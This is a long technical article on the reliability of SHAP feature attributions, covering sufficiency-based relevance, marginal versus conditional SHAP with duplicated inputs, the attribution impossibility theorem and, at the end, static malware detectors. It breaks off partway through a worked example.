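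The reverse does not hold. In the AND gate at (0, 0), both inputs are locally irrelevant, but either x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 alone keeps the lamp dark. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {x1} and {x2}, which makes both inputs relevant. At (1, 0), the two notions agree about the switch, because the only minimal sufficient set is {x2}.

In the model that switches between x1 + x2 and x3 + x4, the only minimal sufficient set at the example instance is {x1, x2, x6}. The inactive inputs x3 and x4 are irrelevant, although each has a higher SHAP score than x1 or x2.

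### Theorems for yes/no functions

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that functions with such mismatches exist for any number of yes/no inputs above a small minimum. They assumed all combinations of inputs are equally likely, so conditional SHAP gives the same scores here too. The table shows the smallest example of each construction.

| Mismatch | Number of inputs | Example function | Instance | SHAP scores, in order |
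|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 3 or more | x1 AND x2 if x3 = 0; x1 if x3 = 1 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 |
| A relevant input scores zero | any odd number from 3 | x1 if x3 = 0; x2 if x3 = 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
| Both in one instance | any even number from 4 | x1 AND x2 if x3 = 0; otherwise x1 if x4 = 0 and x2 if x4 = 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.125, −0.333, 0.083, 0 |
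| An irrelevant input has the largest score in size | 4 or more | 1 if x4 = 1 and exactly one of x1, x2 and x3 is 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

All four constructions add one or two switches to simpler functions. To give an irrelevant input a nonzero score, one takes two functions, the second of which outputs 1 whenever the first does and in some other cases too. The new input selects the second function, at an instance where both output 0. Any set of the other inputs that guarantees a 0 from the second function also guarantees it from the first, so no minimal sufficient set needs the switch. But selecting the second function raises the average output, so the switch gets a positive score. (The AND gate at (1, 0) already has this mismatch with only two inputs.)

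The construction gives a relevant input a score of zero by using two copies of one function, each with its own inputs, and a switch that chooses between them. At the instance, both copies have the same input values and output 1. So if the switch raises the average in one coalition, it lowers the average by the same amount in the coalition that swaps the two copies' inputs. In the three-input example, the switch contributes −1/4 when only x1 is held, +1/4 when only x2 is held, and 0 otherwise.

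The switch's score of zero counts less against the attribution method than the investor's does. Flipping the switch leaves the output at 1 because the other copy also outputs 1. The switch is relevant only because it belongs to the sufficient set {x2, x3}, and zero is the correct score for someone who wants to know the effect of changing the switch alone. The same is true of x4 in the four-input example that combines both mismatches.

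No yes/no function can reproduce the investor's case. If an input guarantees a prediction of 1 by itself, holding it fixed brings the average output to 1, the highest possible value. This never lowers the average, and it raises the average when the input comes first, so the input's score must be positive. If the bits are independent and fair, no other input can outrank it. A deciding input can score zero only if the model has outputs both above and below the prediction, like the 3 and the −5 around the investor's 1.

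### Regression and smooth models

Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two continuous inputs, x1 and x2, each uniform between −1/2 and 3/2. The output is x1 if x1 is at least 1/2. If x1 is smaller, the output is x2 + 1 when x2 is at least 1/2, and x2 − 2 otherwise. At (1, 1), SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1/2, although holding x1 at 1 fixes the output at 1 whatever x2 is.

Létoffé and colleagues also built a continuous version, since this model jumps at the boundaries between its formulas and could be dismissed as unrealistic. The continuous version is defined on the square from 0 to 2 by four formulas that agree where they meet. Its output is 1 everywhere on the line x1 = 1. The slopes elsewhere depend on a positive number a and are chosen so that the values of v are 1 − a, 1, 1 + a and 1, as in the general version of their table. (The investor's table has a = 1.)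 Again x1 scores 0, and x2 scores a, which can be arbitrarily large. Yet at (1, 1) the output rises with x1, with a slope of 1 on one side and 1 + 4a on the other, while small changes in x2 do not change it.

The model is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slopes never exceed a fixed limit. Researchers use this property to make models robust to small input changes, but it does not prevent this failure. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth the remaining kinks by replacing the formulas in narrow strips around them with polynomials that have matching values and derivatives. This leaves the averages unchanged, so the scores stay the same. Requiring a smooth model therefore does not prevent the failure either.

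### How often it happens

An existence proof gives little information about how often trained models behave this way. For most of these kinds of mismatch, Huang and Marques-Silva also gave lower bounds, which they call fairly loose, on the number of functions affected, but they gave none for the kind in which an irrelevant input has the largest score. With nine inputs, the construction for a relevant input with a score of zero yields 65,534 of the more than 10^154 possible yes/no functions.

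In the investor's case, the account scores exactly zero only by coincidence. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, worked out the scores for any table of this shape. If the account returns c, and shares return g in a good year and b in a bad one, the account scores (4c − 3g − b)/8 and the good year scores (g − b)/8. The account therefore scores zero only if c = (3g + b)/4. If the account returned 1.01 instead of 1, its score would be 0.005.

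The ranking can be wrong without such a coincidence. The good year outranks the account whenever the account's return, c, lies between the average return on shares and their return in a good year. With the same returns on shares as before, that means any c between −1 and 3.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) checked all 65,536 functions of four yes/no inputs at all 16 combinations of input values.

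| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Share of all instances (at most, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant input scores zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input scores nonzero and a relevant one zero | 3.96% | 0.5% |

The percentages of functions are higher than the percentages of instances because one bad instance out of 16 is enough to count a function. The exercise also weights every possible function equally, and most of these are arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to reproduce.

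Huang and Marques-Silva ran a better test on trained models, fitting decision trees to six small artificial datasets, including parity and multiplexer problems. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of instances, depending on the dataset, but no relevant input scored zero.

In a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one at 151 of 768 instances (20%). In a textbook tree for judging whether a watermelon is ripe, this happened at 82 of 486 instances (17%). For decision diagrams built from five other datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33%.

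Relevant inputs with a score of zero were much rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva report two instances in the meningitis tree, where the patient's zone (rural, peri-urban or urban) scored zero. In both, petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) guaranteed the diagnosis by themselves. The zone was relevant only because it belonged to a different sufficient set, with age, seizures and headache. That zero would probably not seriously mislead a doctor.

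The 768 instances are all the possible combinations of the tree's inputs, and the scores treat every combination as equally likely, so the wrong rankings could be more or less common among real patients. Huang and Marques-Silva consider frequency irrelevant because a single counterexample refutes a theory. One counterexample is enough to refute the theory that SHAP scores always reflect relevance, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the scores would still want to know how often they mislead on its own patients.

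### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues do not blame Shapley's formula for these results. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), they keep the formula but change v(S) from the average output to the probability of getting the instance's prediction when the inputs in S are held fixed and the others are random.

| | Investor at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing held | 1/2 | 3/4 |
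| v with x1 held | 1 | 1/2 |
| v with x2 held | 1/2 | 1 |
| v with both held | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| Score of x2 | 0 | 3/8 |

The investor's scores now match relevance, but the useless switch in the AND gate still gets −1/8, its old SHAP score with the sign reversed. When a model outputs only 0 or 1 and predicts 0, the chance of the same prediction is 1 minus the average output, so every score changes sign. When it predicts 1, the two value functions are identical. The theorems about yes/no functions therefore also apply to the new scores, which Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge can still mislead.

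The change matters more for a model with several classes. If −5, 1 and 3 were labels for three classes, their average would be meaningless, and so would SHAP scores based on it. But people who apply SHAP to a classifier usually explain the probability of one class. If the model outputs only a class, that probability is 1 or 0, and its average is the chance that the model makes the same prediction. For such classifiers, the change is mostly the same as using SHAP in the usual way.

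Létoffé and colleagues tested the new value function on six small decision trees with more than two classes. The ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the modified tool did so for none. All six trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the rate of 43 in 112 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

They also propose a stricter value function, in which v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. When inputs are added one at a time, exactly one of them completes a sufficient set, and an input's score is the share of possible orders in which it does so. Létoffé and colleagues proved that an input scores zero with this function exactly when it is irrelevant. The investor's account scores 1 and the good year scores 0. For the unplugged lamp, the plug scores 1 and the switch scores 0. When both of the lamp's inputs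 are off, each scores 1/2.

These scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they do not show whether an input pushed the output up or down, or how far. Létoffé and colleagues showed that computing them is NP-hard (no fast general method is known or expected) even for some types of circuit for which ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper mainly about database queries, explains that any measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant inputs has the same problem, because computing it would also determine which inputs are relevant, and that is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers.

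*The Explanation Game* (2025) describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the strict scores from a limited number of orders. For complex models, it checks whether a set is sufficient only against a sample of inputs. The sample can miss inputs that would show the set is insufficient, so some insufficient sets may pass the check, especially in models with many inputs.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compare the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on trained models ranging from logistic regression to a neural network. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few places. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data, between 0.3 and 0.4 for logistic regression on the "adult" dataset, and 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially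 no correlation" between the two tools. This conclusion is too strong for the iris tree and about right for the digit network.

Low agreement between the tools suggests that the choice between them often matters in practice. It does not show on its own which ranking is better, because the tools measure different things.

### Guaranteeing a prediction and departing from the average

The obvious objection is that sufficiency is about what guarantees this prediction, while SHAP divides up the difference between the prediction and the average. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this objection in their paper on published trees and reply that they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning that made them not misleading in such cases.

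A nonzero score for an irrelevant input can still be meaningful, as the meningitis tree shows. One patient is over five, lives in a rural area and has no petechiae. Age and zone together guarantee a positive diagnosis, so the absence of petechiae is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives it −0.14, which is larger in magnitude than the zone's 0.04. Across all the tree's possible inputs, though, the absence of petechiae does make the diagnosis less likely. A doctor might well want to see that the model reached its diagnosis despite evidence against it, which a list of sufficient sets would not show.

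The reply is weaker in the investor example. Holding the account fixed moves the average return from 0 to 1, which is the whole difference that SHAP explains. The account scores zero only because SHAP averages this increase with the account's effect in the other order, where fixing the good year first raises the expected return to 2 and fixing the account then lowers it to 1. A reader could accept this as a fair way to divide the difference and still think it a poor way to rank the inputs.

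Descriptions of Shapley values are partly to blame. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Shapley's rule guarantees this only for an input that never changes v. The good year does change v, because it matters to people who own shares. The rule also doesn't imply that an input with a score of zero has no influence.

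Sufficiency also has weaknesses. An input that can alter the prediction in only one combination out of a million counts as relevant, just like one that alters it half the time. The guarantee must also hold for combinations of inputs outside the data, so a £200,000 loan with a £40 monthly repayment can stop a set from being sufficient even if no such loan exists. Checking sufficiency only against real data avoids this, but then the guarantee covers only the cases in the data.

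In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in publications that rely on SHAP. They quote a 2025 defence of SHAP based on its demonstrated effectiveness and its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Their examples give good reason to recheck any study that treated a low SHAP score as proof that a model's prediction did not depend on an input, but much weaker reason to doubt a study that used SHAP only to describe how predictions differ from the average.

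## Two inputs that always carry the same value

Most of the inputs in the cases so far were independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP gave the same scores. When one input duplicates another, the two versions can give completely different scores. Suppose a bank records whether an applicant owns a home in two columns, x1 and x2, and fills both from the same source. Half of the applicants own a home, so the data contain (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are off-data inputs. The instance to explain is (1, 1), an applicant who owns a home.

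### A column the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model whose output equals the first input, f = x1, regardless of the second.

| Held at the instance's values | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rules disagree only when x2 alone is held fixed. Marginal SHAP then draws x1 from all applicants, so the average output stays at 1/2. Conditional SHAP draws x1 from the applicants with x2 = 1, who all have x1 = 1, so the average rises to 1. Marginal SHAP gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever bit is fixed first raises the average by 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each bit a score of 1/4, even though the model never uses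 x2.

The copy does not have to be exact. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, work through the same model with two normally distributed inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance σ. At (0, 1) the prediction is 0, which is also the average, yet conditional SHAP gives the unused input σ/2 and the used one −σ/2. (The paper prints −σ/2 for the unused input, but the formula it evaluates there is the one for x1.)

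*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same effect in a trained model. The linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, used only three of ten measurements, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Shapley's rule allows such scores, so Sundararajan and Najmi add a requirement, which they call Dummy, that a feature the model never refers to should score zero. Only marginal SHAP meets this requirement.

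### A model that returns 0 for every applicant

The model g = x1 AND NOT x2 returns 1 only if the first column contains "owner" and the second contains "not an owner". A bank might use it to catch inconsistent records. This data has no such records, so g returns 0 for every applicant.

| Held at the instance's values | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
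| x2 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

When no column is held fixed, marginal SHAP uses whole rows of data, so it correctly computes an average of 0. The 1/2 appears when x1 is held at 1 and half of the rows supply x2 = 0, which produces the input (1, 0), where g returns 1. The score of x1 is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4, and the score of x2 is the average of 0 and −1/2, which is −1/4. Conditional SHAP never runs the model on (1, 0) and gives both columns a score of 0.

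If g returned 100 at (1, 0) instead of 1, the marginal scores would be 25 and −25, and no applicant's prediction would change. The same calculation works for any model h of the two copies. At (1, 1), the marginal scores are

x1: ¼·[h(1, 1) − h(0, 0)] + ¼·[h(1, 0) − h(0, 1)]

x2: ¼·[h(1, 1) − h(0, 0)] − ¼·[h(1, 0) − h(0, 1)]

The first term uses only real inputs and equals the conditional score, while the second uses only inputs that never occur in the data. The model's outputs for real applicants therefore determine the sum of the two marginal scores, but the difference between the scores depends only on its outputs for impossible applicants.

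LIME also runs g on (1, 0), because it draws every input separately. For LIME, explaining g at (1, 1) is equivalent to explaining the unplugged lamp with the second bit relabelled, so at the default width for two columns the scores are 0.39 and −0.61. A narrower kernel described the lamp instance better, but here it moves the scores towards 0 and −1, because both points one change away from (1, 1) never occur in the data. CLIQUE, which changes one input at a time, has the same problem and gives x2 a score of 1/2.

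*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) shows that path-dependent SHAP, which relies on branch counts, can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function. Two hand-built trees for g give an example. If the tree splits on x1 first, all the training rows in the x1 = 1 branch have x2 = 1, so holding x1 at 1 leaves the average output at 0 and both columns score 0. If it splits on x2 first, half of the rows go down the x2 = 0 branch, where holding x1 at 1 gives an output of 1, and the scores are 1/4 for x1 and −1/4 for x2.

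Another variant draws every feature outside the coalition separately, so it breaks the link between the copies even when neither is held fixed. For g, it starts from an average of 1/4, although the real average is 0, and gives scores of 1/8 and −3/8. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, analysts rated this variant the clearest, even though it relies on cases that do not exist.

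### Retraining without one of the copies

Suppose the label the bank wants to predict always equals x1. LOCO, which retrains the model without one column at a time, gives both copies a score of zero, because a model trained without one copy can use the other and loses no accuracy.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this correlation distortion. They accept that the zero is correct, since either column can be dropped if the other is kept, but they expect users to conclude that the outcome does not depend on that column. A bank that deleted both columns because each scored zero would lose the information they carry.

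Shapley values based on predictive accuracy have the opposite fault in one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's examples. All d inputs are copies, and the outcome depends on every input except X1, with the same coefficient γ. LOCO gives X1 zero, but its Shapley value can be large. (The paper gives γ²d². Dividing the explained variance equally among the copies gives γ²(d − 1)²/d when each input has variance 1, which also grows with d.)

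The Shapley value is larger because it also counts the gain when X1 is added first. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed that retraining can give similar results to conditional SHAP. They trained a random forest to predict whether someone had taken LSD, using ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP scores of the original forest, averaged over the data.

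Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe a decorrelated LOCO, the value LOCO would have if the input were independent of the rest. In a linear model, this value depends only on the input's own coefficient. But computing it for the bank's columns requires the expected outcome at (1, 0), and no applicant has those values. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" because it replaces the distortion from correlation with other kinds of bias, especially where data are sparse.

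### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP treats observing a value as equivalent to setting it. Observing x2 = 1 in a record implies that x1 = 1 too, but overwriting x2 with a 1 leaves x1 as it was.

Their argument separates the real feature, whether the applicant owns a home, from the number that enters the model. Real features may influence each other in complicated ways, but the numbers in the two columns do not. Each column is a separate input to a program, and the inputs cause the output. To find the effect of the inputs in S, one should therefore set them to the instance's values and let the remaining inputs vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference,

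E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where "do" stands for setting the values by hand. The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. On this view, Lundberg and Lee had proposed the wrong definition in their SHAP paper and the right approximation to it, and later attempts to estimate the conditional average more accurately were a step in the wrong direction.

The argument is convincing for f = x1, where overwriting x2 never changes the output and x2 scores 0. It also correctly describes the program g. Changing x2 from 1 to 0 at (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, so x2 = 1 does keep the output at 0.

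That matters to the bank if (1, 0) could ever occur, for example because a clerk mistypes an entry or the bank starts to fill the two columns from different sources. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the marginal version for reconstructing a model's decision boundary, where impossible combinations such as teenage grandmothers may not matter much. It adds that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases, including ones unlike any in the data. Such a regulator would find g's scores of 1/4 and −1/4 informative. A home owner who asks why the model returned 0 would learn more from being told that it returns 0 for everyone.

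### The objection that nobody has tested the model there

Frye and colleagues reply that a model's output on inputs that don't occur in the data is largely an accident of training. In the bank's data, x1 and x2 are always equal, so the functions x1, x2, x1 AND x2, and x1 OR x2 all fit the label x1 equally well. Nothing in the data favors one function over another, yet the one the model learns determines how marginal SHAP splits the credit, a result they describe as garbage in, garbage out.

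One test used artificial data with 20 inputs, all noisy copies of one hidden bit. In 1% of the rows, the first five inputs were copies of the opposite bit, and an outlier-detection model called an isolation forest learned to identify these rows perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five mismatched inputs the highest scores. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

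The experiment supports the case against marginal SHAP, but for a somewhat different reason from the one Frye and colleagues give. The forest is a larger version of g and detects copies that disagree. Marginal SHAP often creates such disagreements when it mixes two rows, and the forest correctly flags them. The problem is that marginal SHAP compares the outlier with a group that is itself full of outliers.

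Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to rely less on the column for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal score for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. The two home-ownership columns show how this can happen. If x1 recorded sex and x2 were a perfect proxy for it, switching the model from f = x1 to f = x2 would lower the marginal score of sex from 1/2 to 0 without changing anyone's prediction.

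Someone who wants to know whether men and women get different predictions would do better with the conditional score of 1/4. But Sundararajan and Najmi describe a case in which developers obey a rule against using a certain feature, and conditional SHAP may still make it look as if they broke the rule. Conditional SHAP gives x1 and x2 the same scores under either model, so it cannot show which column the model uses.

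### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose settling the dispute by choosing the method that fits the user's purpose. They recommend marginal SHAP, which they call "true to the model", for finding out how a particular model works, and conditional SHAP, which they call "true to the data", for using a model to learn about the world. They ran one experiment for each purpose.

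In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much setting the feature to its average lowers the output. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, and whether that is true depends on the causal relations between the features.

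The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. The two-bit example shows why. If the true cause is x2 but the Lasso picks x1, marginal SHAP gives x2 zero. Conditional SHAP gives both inputs 1/4, which keeps x2 on the list but does not distinguish it from x1.

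Changing the model had much the same effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, so changing the model can be a faster way to share credit among correlated genes than changing the explanation.

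Other authors match the two versions to purposes in a similar way, but they do not always agree on which version an industry needs. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, written at the US lender Discover, prefers marginal scores for explaining specific models and notes that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional scores for risk management because marginal ones can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. Gnasso considers the conditional version the relevant one for finding which features carry information about the prediction, and regards the marginal version's off-data inputs as a real drawback for that purpose.

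The distinction works well for f, which reads only x1 even though the two columns are equally informative in the data. The phrase "true to the data" fits g less well. Even if home owners do repay their loans more often, conditional SHAP gives both columns of g zero, because it averages the model's outputs, which are 0 for everyone. Its scores reflect the real relation between home ownership and repayment only if the model has learned that relation. Frye and colleagues state that conditional scores converge to an explanation of how the inputs predict the label as the model approaches the best possible one.

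### Objections to both versions

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two a "catch-22". They object to conditional SHAP mainly because its scores depend on which columns the explanation includes. For f = x1, the first column scores 1/2 if the explanation leaves out the second column and 1/4 if it includes both.

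Listing a copy can even change the score of an unrelated feature. In the example of the lamp that is switched on but unplugged, the switch scored 1/8 and the plug −3/8. If we add a third column that duplicates the plug, conditional SHAP gives the switch a non-zero change only when it comes before both copies of the plug, which happens in a third of all orders instead of half. The switch's score falls to ⅓·¼ = 1/12, even though the lamp works as before. Each copy of the plug scores −1/6, for a total of −1/3 instead of the original −3/8. Marginal SHAP keeps the original scores and gives the extra column zero, provided the model ignores that column.

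They object that marginal SHAP depends on parts of the model unrelated to what the model learned. Their example is a feature built as the product of two others, X3 = X1·X2. Almost any mixture of rows violates this equation, so the model has to respond to inputs unlike anything in its training. They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. The formula for two copies implies that a developer could give x1 any marginal score by choosing suitable outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), without changing any real prediction.

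Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two versions of SHAP is not a fatal flaw, since each is meaningful in the right application. This answers the complaint about having to choose between them, but it does not help someone who has already chosen conditional SHAP decide whether x2 belongs on the list.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tried to combine the two versions. Blöbaum and Minorics had put forward the intervention argument with Janzing in 2019. By 2023 they still rejected conditional SHAP for mistaking correlation for influence, but they also criticised marginal SHAP for relying on off-data inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the inputs in S by hand and then averages only over the resulting inputs that resemble the data:

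v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

where Z is the region that counts as realistic.

When the two columns are exact copies, the compromise gives the same scores as conditional SHAP. Setting x1 to 1 produces (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the filter removes (1, 0). Both of g's columns then score 0, but both of f's score 1/4, including the one f doesn't use, which should get no credit under the intervention argument. If the columns disagreed in a few records and Z included those combinations, the filter would remove nothing and the scores would match those of marginal SHAP. The scores for f therefore depend on how rare a combination must be for the method to treat it as unrealistic.

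### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

The models x1 and x2 make the same prediction for every applicant, so no test on the bank's data could distinguish them. Marginal SHAP gives the two columns attributions of 1/2 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 1/2 for the second. Each explanation is correct for its own model. Retraining the bank's model with a different random seed might therefore reverse the explanation without changing any prediction.

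Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem. It concerns the overall importance of features in a model, for example each feature's average absolute SHAP score, and the rankings one can make from it. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
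- It is stable if it is the same for all models in the class under study.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, the model class contains one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

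The two columns are enough to follow the proof. A complete ranking must put one column first, say x1. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x1 first for the model x2 as well. But x2 is more important in that model, so the ranking is not faithful to it. A ranking that puts x2 first is likewise not faithful to the model x1. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

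Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption from symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that for every model in the class, the version with those features swapped is also in the class. Then for any model that relies more on one feature, there is an equally accurate model that relies more on the other, as with x1 and x2. Correlation alone does not guarantee this. In a LendingClub dataset of 32,581 loans, three groups of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but their order stayed stable because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

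The theorem doesn't apply to conditional SHAP when the copies are exact. Conditional SHAP then gives both columns equal scores in every model, so no model favours either column and the theorem's assumption fails. A ranking that always put x1 first would technically meet all three definitions, though the order would be meaningless. When the correlation is high but not perfect, conditional scores can differ, and Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to features with equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure.

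Their experiments provide little evidence about that extension. In place of conditional SHAP, they used the SHAP library's "interventional" mode, which is marginal SHAP, and they warn that it does not exactly implement the conditional version. The results are also hard to reconcile. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' effects, the order flips 48% of the time in one table and never in another.

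### Rankings that change with the random seed

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to measure how often this happens. On each dataset they trained 20 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score, and examined every pair with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one such pair. Correlated pairs occurred in 71 of the datasets, and 52 of the 77 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

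A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, which helps explain why wide tables do so badly. That pair may be two features ranked so low that nobody would mention them in a report. Most of the datasets come from a benchmarking collection, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that carefully prepared commercial data may be more stable. But 20 models can miss some instability, so the researchers regard 68% as a lower bound. They give the survey's chance of detecting a flip rate at the threshold as about 60% in one passage and 32% in another, so it is unclear how far above 68% the true figure might be.

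Some of the unstable pairs clearly matter. In a widely used breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, Caraker and colleagues compared explanations from 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% had a different top reason for rejection depending on the model.

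Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, averages absolute SHAP scores over many separately trained models, preferably 25 or more, and reports a tie when two features are indistinguishable. It trades completeness for stability. For the models x1 and x2, the average gives each column 1/4, as conditional SHAP does for either model alone. For g and its twin, x2 AND NOT x1, it also gives each column 1/4, although both models return 0 for every applicant, because absolute values keep the off-data scores from cancelling. If the bank has deployed only the model x1, an applicant cannot learn from a tie which column to have corrected when one contains a mistake.

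## Malware detectors with overlapping file features

The bank's two home-ownership columns repeat each other exactly. Real tables more often contain many columns that partly repeat each other, as the features of malware detectors do. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, September 2026) argues that analysts should not rely on SHAP alone to explain these detectors. Its formulas are correct, but its experiments support a narrower conclusion.

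### What a detector reads from a program file

A static detector classifies a program without running it. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presents a widely used format that describes a Windows program in eight groups of features.

| Group | What it records |
|---|---|
| General | file size, number of imported functions, whether the file has a signature |
| Header | target machine, timestamp, software versions |
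| Imports | functions the program takes from other libraries |
| Exports | functions it offers to other programs |
| Sections | name, size and entropy of each part of the file |
| Byte histogram | how often each of the 256 byte values occurs |
| Byte-entropy histogram | how often byte values occur in stretches of low or high entropy |
| Strings | amount and kind of readable text, including web addresses and file paths |

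Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and is high for compressed or encrypted data.

Some of these groups overlap by design. The two histograms count the same bytes, and the general group includes a count of the functions listed in the imports group. Others are correlated because one property of the file affects them all. The most important is packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it at run time. Packing makes the bytes look random and hides most of the readable text. It can also change the section names. The packer UPX, for example, creates sections called UPX0 and UPX1. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues found packing in about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign ones (*When Malware is Packin' Heat*).

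Mohseni and colleagues trained LightGBM and XGBoost detectors on three datasets. Both build many decision trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table lists each detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one.

| Dataset | Files in the dataset | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | 1.1 million | 0.990 | 0.990 |
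| EMBER-2024 | 3.2 million | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| BODMAS | 134,435 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

EMBER-2018 and the *BODMAS Malware Dataset* describe each file with the same set of 2,381 numerical features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to 2,568 features, with new groups for digital signatures and for data directories, which record where a file keeps things like debugging data.

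### Equal credit for every sign of the same factor

Suppose m features each reveal the same hidden factor, such as how a file was packed, and the detector uses only the first of them. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/m of the credit:

1. With no feature held fixed, v(∅) is the average output.
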